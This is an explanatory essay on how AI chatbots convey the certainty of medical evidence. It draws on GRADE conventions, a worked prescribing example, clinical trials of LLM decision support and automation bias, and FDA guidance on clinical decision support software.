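Readers also judge how far to trust an answer from cues that have little to do with the evidence. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in 2025, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews research showing that a model's hedges don't reliably reflect its confidence and may not mean what people expect. One study covered in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe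 or the user sounded anxious, as a seriously ill patient might.

A "may" in a chatbot's answer could therefore reflect weak evidence, the model's uncertainty about its answer, or a general tendency to hedge. The table compares three ways of presenting the asthma result.

| Format | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged sentence | The drug may reduce asthma attacks. | Whether a published review uses the same qualifier |
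| Explicit label | The drug may prevent about 20 asthma attacks per 1,000 patients a year (low certainty). | Whether the label matches a published rating, and whether "may" fits the label |
| Label with reasons | The same sentence, followed by: "We took off one level because most of the data come from unblinded trials, and one because the interval runs from 38 fewer attacks to 3 more." | Whether the trials were unblinded, whether the interval is right, and whether each problem justifies a deduction |

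The hedged sentence is the easiest to read, but a reader who doesn't know GRADE's conventions can't tell that "may" stands for a particular level. Adding the label solves this problem. A program could also compare the qualifier with the label to catch some of the mismatched wording that Gumus found, although it would miss an answer in which both were wrong.

Only the format with reasons lets a reader dispute the rating. A doctor who thinks that lack of blinding hardly matters for this outcome could add back the level deducted for it and read the result as "probably reduces". Reviewers already publish similar information in summary of findings tables. According to *Core GRADE 6*, these tables give the relative and absolute effects, the certainty of the evidence and a plain-language summary. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues limit them to seven outcomes, each in its own row, so readers can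 see that certainty differs between benefits and harms.

The reasons a model gives for its rating can mislead readers. The small models that Ajdovec and colleagues tested sometimes invented details, and a longer answer may seem more trustworthy whether or not its reasons are true. Developers can reduce both problems by limiting each reason to a fact readers can look up, such as the confidence interval, and linking it to the passage it came from.

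## When overstated evidence could change treatment

A clinician who mistakes weak evidence for strong evidence may still choose the right treatment. The mistake changes the choice only if it moves the clinician's belief past the point where the expected benefit outweighs the harm. That point depends on the treatment and the patient.

### A worked decision

In an invented example, a drug prevents 4 heart attacks per 100 patients if it works and none if it doesn't. Either way, it causes 2 serious bleeds per 100, and patients consider a bleed as bad as a heart attack. If $p$ is the probability that the drug works, the expected net benefit in events per 100 patients is:

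$$\text{net benefit} = 4p - 2$$

The drug is worth giving only if $p$ is above 0.5. Suppose the studies justify a belief of 0.4. The drug would then be expected to cause a net harm of 0.4 events per 100 patients, so a well-informed clinician wouldn't prescribe it. If a chatbot describes the same studies as convincing and the clinician's belief rises to 0.7, the drug seems to have a net benefit of 0.8 events per 100 patients. The clinician therefore prescribes it, even though the expected net harm is still 0.4.

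These probabilities are only for illustration. GRADE levels aren't probabilities, so "low certainty" doesn't mean a 40% chance that a treatment works.

| Justified belief | Belief after reading the answer | Effect on the choice | Expected cost per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Prescribes instead of holding back | 0.4 events |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | None | None |
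| 0.7 | 0.4 | Holds back instead of prescribing | 0.8 events |

A model that hedges too much can therefore do as much damage as one that overstates, or more.

The break-even probability is the harm divided by the benefit, so it varies between patients. People with twice the risk of a heart attack might avoid 8 heart attacks per 100, which lowers the break-even point to 0.25. Prescribing is then the right choice at both 0.4 and 0.7, so the chatbot's exaggeration doesn't change the decision. If the drug caused 3 bleeds instead of 2, the break-even point for the original patients would be 0.75, and the clinician would not prescribe at either probability.

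Large overstatements do disproportionate damage. Suppose clinicians face many decisions like the original one, with justified beliefs spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. In Boutron and colleagues' trial, spin raised clinicians' ratings of benefit by about 0.07, if their 0-to-10 scale is treated as a probability. Raising every belief by that much changes about 12% of the choices, all of them close calls, and causes an average of 0.016 extra events per 100 patients across all the decisions. Raising every belief by 0.3 changes half of the choices and causes an average of 0.3 extra events per 100 patients. The larger overstatement is about four times the size of the smaller one but causes about 18 times as many extra events.

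Overstated evidence can do harm even when it doesn't change which drug a clinician recommends. A clinician who is too sure of the drug may keep a patient on it too long, and a patient who fears bleeding more than heart attacks might have refused it if told how uncertain the benefit was.

### Trials of model advice

Most trials of decision support test whether access to a model improves decisions, not whether overstated evidence makes them worse. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 92 American physicians to use their usual resources with or without GPT-4. The physicians had an hour to answer questions about tests and treatment for up to five written cases based on real patients. Experts had agreed on a scoring guide for each case, and the graders didn't know which group had written an answer.

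Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The scoring guides listed every answer the experts considered reasonable, and nobody was likely to give them all, so scores this low don't mean poor care.

The scoring is a poor test for overstated evidence, though. Graders gave points for right answers but deducted none for wrong ones, so a physician who added a poorly supported treatment to a sensible plan would not have scored lower. Longer answers also tended to score higher. The published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, reports that the difference fell to 3.7 points after adjusting for length. It also includes an exploratory analysis of possible harm, in which a bad treatment would count against a physician.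 Raters found a medium or high likelihood of harm in 12.7% of responses from the GPT-4 group and 14.3% from the other group, and severe potential harm in 7.7% and 7.5%, respectively. GPT-4 doesn't seem to have made the plans much more dangerous, but the trial didn't measure whether it described the evidence accurately.

An earlier trial by Goh's group found less benefit on diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 50 physicians worked through cases and had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (−4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had it must often have failed to get or use its best answers. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial tested neither explanation. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes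 that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

AI Consult is a language model built into the medical records system of Penda Health, a group of clinics in Kenya. It checks what clinicians enter and flags possible mistakes. A study of nearly 40,000 patient visits to 15 clinics compared clinicians who had the tool with others who didn't. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study had funding from OpenAI, according to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*.

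In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. (Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.) The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't.

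Those raw rates are slightly better without the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) favours the tool. The adjustment accounts for clinic and clinician, and the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics were sicker, the raw comparison would be unfair. In absolute terms, the adjusted estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more.

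According to the abstract, the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" and any benefit is probably modest. The second statement is the better summary, because the interval includes no effect but lies mostly on the side of benefit. A GRADE reviewer using no effect as the threshold would lower the certainty that there is a benefit by at least one level for imprecision, so the strongest wording allowed would be "likely reduces". The trial was also small for such a rare outcome. By the optimal information size formula, detecting a 25% reduction from a failure rate of 2% would take about 21,600 patients, more than twice as many as the trial had.

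Expert reviewers rated clinicians' records as better when the clinicians used the tool. The odds that reviewers considered the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high, and the increase was similar for the diagnosis. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure. A model can improve clinicians' records without much changing patients' treatment, so a trial of certainty ratings should also record the treatment patients receive.

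Members of the public have more trouble using a model than clinicians do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read about a patient's symptoms, named conditions that might explain them, and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a web search or what they already knew.

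| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people who used a chatbot, but the groups chose the right action about equally often. In 16 of the 30 sampled conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message left out important information. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or slightly more, but users often left it out of their final answer.

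The task concerned symptoms, not the evidence for treatments. But a model would have to convey a certainty rating in the same kind of conversation, and a reader who overlooks the name of a disease could easily overlook "low certainty" too.

Companies have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones. In 2026, the researchers added a randomised study to *First, do NOHARM* (2025), testing a newer model, GPT-5.4, with 101 physicians. Each physician worked on two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The study again varied the kind of help physicians received, but not how that help described the evidence.

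### When the advice is wrong

Overstated evidence is a form of wrong advice, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how doctors respond to a more obvious form. In this 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had deliberately inserted in three of the six cases.

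Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. The average covers all six cases, but only three had errors. If the errors affected accuracy only on those three, it fell by about 28 points on them, to roughly 57%.

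The trial's conclusion is that wrong recommendations make doctors perform worse by causing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. But the comparison group had good advice, so some of the 28-point gap probably arose because the doctors with flawed recommendations missed out on that help. If doctors working alone would have scored 70% on the three altered cases, about half of the gap would come from missing help and half from harm. A third group working without the model would have separated the two effects.

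It's also hard to know whether exaggerated certainty would affect treatment more or less than a wrong diagnosis would. A wrong diagnosis is usually the more serious error, but a doctor can check it against the symptoms described in the case. A doctor has to know the trials or look up the review to notice that a chatbot has presented low-certainty evidence as high-certainty.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing the sources solves this problem. The study used CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and answers dermatology questions with citations. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

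Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. There was no group without CORA, so some of that gain may come from thinking about the question twice. The more interesting results concern the cases in which CORA and the physician disagreed and one of them was right:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
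| CORA was wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when CORA's wrong answer seemed to have support. Chanda and colleagues point out that the numbers are small and that the study didn't assign support levels at random. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. The citations may therefore have changed fewer minds than it appears from the table.

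The physicians also had little chance to judge how strong the evidence was. The researchers asked them only whether a passage contained enough information to support the answer, and hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks. A passage about one small, unblinded trial could pass that test as support for the claim that a treatment works. To catch an overstatement, a physician would need to ask how well the underlying studies support the claim, and citations alone don't prompt that question.

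A doctor who asks a chatbot before forming an opinion may also be easier to mislead than the physicians in CORA's study, who had to commit to an answer before seeing the system's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to a model's recommendation when they saw it first.

Clinicians can also rely on a model too little. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that AI Consult gave with a red alert, its most serious kind. They rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. In 71.6% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. If clinicians often ignore good advice, they will probably ignore some exaggerated advice too, which limits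 the damage overstatement can do.

### Has anyone tested overstated certainty?

A brief search found no trial that randomly assigned clinicians to see a model's accurate or exaggerated ratings of the certainty of evidence and then measured their treatment decisions. Several studies partly resemble such a trial.

In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave 420 American physicians descriptions of primary care cases that involved an AI tool. They varied how much information the physicians received about the tool and whether it recommended treatment. *Show me the evidence* (2026) did vary certainty, but in fact-checking outside medicine. Participants saw an AI's verdict on a claim, such as "false", with either high or low certainty. The certainty was the AI's confidence in its verdict, so the experiment can't show how people respond when told that the studies behind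 a claim are weak.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Was the strength of evidence shown, varied or measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, on treatment and tests | Access to GPT-4 | Not varied or measured; physicians might see it in GPT-4's answers or reference works |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Access to AI Consult | Not varied or measured |
| Bean and colleagues | Which chatbot people used, if any | Not varied or measured |
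| Wrong-advice trial in Pakistan | Whether the recommended diagnoses were right | Not varied; the errors concerned diagnoses |
| Chanda and colleagues | Nothing at random; physicians answered before and after seeing CORA | Physicians rated whether sources supported an answer, not how strong the evidence was |
| Kim and colleagues | The decision, the recommendation and the information about the tool | Not varied |
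| *Show me the evidence* | The AI's certainty, correctness and explanation | Model confidence varied, outside medicine |

The case that exaggerated certainty changes treatment therefore rests on separate findings. Spin changes how clinicians rate a treatment's benefit, labels such as "low" and "high" slightly change what the public believes, and doctors sometimes follow a model's wrong diagnosis. It is reasonable to expect a model's overstatement to change some prescriptions, but these studies used different people, tasks and scales, so their results can't be multiplied to estimate how many.

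The trials also can't show that adding labels to a chatbot would help. Physicians might ignore a "low certainty" label, as many clinicians in Kenya ignored alerts, or the label might lead them to avoid useful treatments.

The missing trial wouldn't need to be very large. Researchers could give doctors a patient's details and a model's summary of a treatment. Every summary would give the same estimated benefits and harms, but some would include the reviewers' certainty rating, some a rating one or two levels too high, and some no rating. If 40% of doctors would prescribe with the correct rating and 55% with the exaggerated one, detecting that difference would take about 170 doctors in each of those two groups by the usual formula, with each doctor making one decision. The two groups would total 340 doctors, fewer than Kim and colleagues recruited.

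A trial with only close treatment decisions would make exaggerating the evidence seem more dangerous than it is in ordinary practice, and one with only obvious decisions would make it seem harmless. Researchers could include both kinds of decision and report the results separately.

Researchers could also borrow a method from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment that assigned clinicians to one of three AI systems. Each clinician received advice on all but one randomly chosen case, which let the experimenters observe unaided decisions too. They then compared the quality of the clinicians' decisions with the quality they would have reached by always following the AI. The same comparison would show whether doctors who saw an exaggerated rating had simply accepted it or had weighed it against the rest of the case.

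Decision support also has to meet the standard reviewers apply to drugs. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review of AI in remote consultations, rated the evidence that AI improves diagnosis as low-certainty and the evidence on referral and test decisions as very low-certainty. One of the studies it included, an experiment on strep throat, used AI recommendations that were always correct, so it couldn't have detected harm from trusting incorrect ones. A company that cited these studies as proof that its tool improves care would be overstating the evidence.

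### What deployed tools display

A tool already in use may show clinicians something that looks like a certainty rating but isn't one. AI Consult, for example, shows a red alert when its model flags the information in a patient's record as wrong or harmful. The colour reflects how serious the possible mistake is, not how good the studies behind the advice are, so a clinician can't tell from a red alert whether the advice rests on very low-certainty evidence.

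OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade is meant to label the certainty of the literature itself, but a clinician who sees a "high" rating still needs to know whether reviewers or software assigned it and which outcome it applies to.

Evidence from companies about their own tools deserves the same scrutiny. OpenAI reports that Penda audited 100 outputs from an early version of its assistant and found many helpful and none harmful. That is encouraging, but it shows only that the rate of harmful outputs was probably below about 3%, because at a 3% rate a sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). In the later trial, experts judged 42 of the 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tool had changed and red alerts cover only the most serious cases.

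### What US guidance expects clinicians to be able to check

American law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, which spares its developers the rules for devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance document from January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
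2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records, published studies or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is the most relevant to certainty of evidence. FDA recommends that developers describe, in plain language, the software's purpose, the information it needs, how it produces recommendations and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should also identify anything missing or unusual in the patient's data. Developers should describe the quality and robustness of the studies behind a recommendation, and put the most important information first so users aren't overwhelmed. Developers can meet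 the legal criterion without following these recommendations if they use another suitable approach.

The agency comes close to asking for an evidence rating in one of its examples, where software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks cancer drugs for a particular patient. The doctor should be able to see how the developers selected the studies, find the full reports, and read a brief summary of each study's strength, with details such as the number of patients, the outcomes, whether the study was randomised and what it compared.

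These facts describe individual studies and don't rate the evidence as a whole. Software for the asthma drug could list every trial's size and design without telling a doctor that the certainty of a benefit is low. The example doesn't include a certainty level, the reasons for it, or wording that matches it. A developer could provide all three, and they would help a doctor review the recommendation.

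The guidance says automation bias can lead professionals to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. FDA's solution is to give them enough information and time to check the software's recommendations. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest this may not be enough. Their physicians had the cited passages in front of them and had to rate each one, but still gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The guidance also says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. A developer could include a few exaggerated certainty ratings in such a test and count how many of them users notice.

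Under the third criterion, FDA generally expects software to offer options instead of a single instruction. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that recommends only that option. Whether only one option is appropriate can depend on the strength of the evidence. In the worked example, a tool that treated the heart drug's benefit as nearly certain would present prescribing it as the obvious choice, even though the studies justified not prescribing it.

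Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), which analyzes a version of the guidance issued earlier in January, notes that the agency hadn't settled which decisions count as time-critical. Under the later version, for example, software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can qualify for the lighter treatment, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours can't.

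Covington points out that FDA's guidance concentrates on tools for professionals. Its advice on describing the strength of each study therefore applies to what software shows an oncologist, not to what it tells a patient who asks about the same drug. FDA considers software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers a device and refers its developers to other policies, but it doesn't set out a matching list for them.
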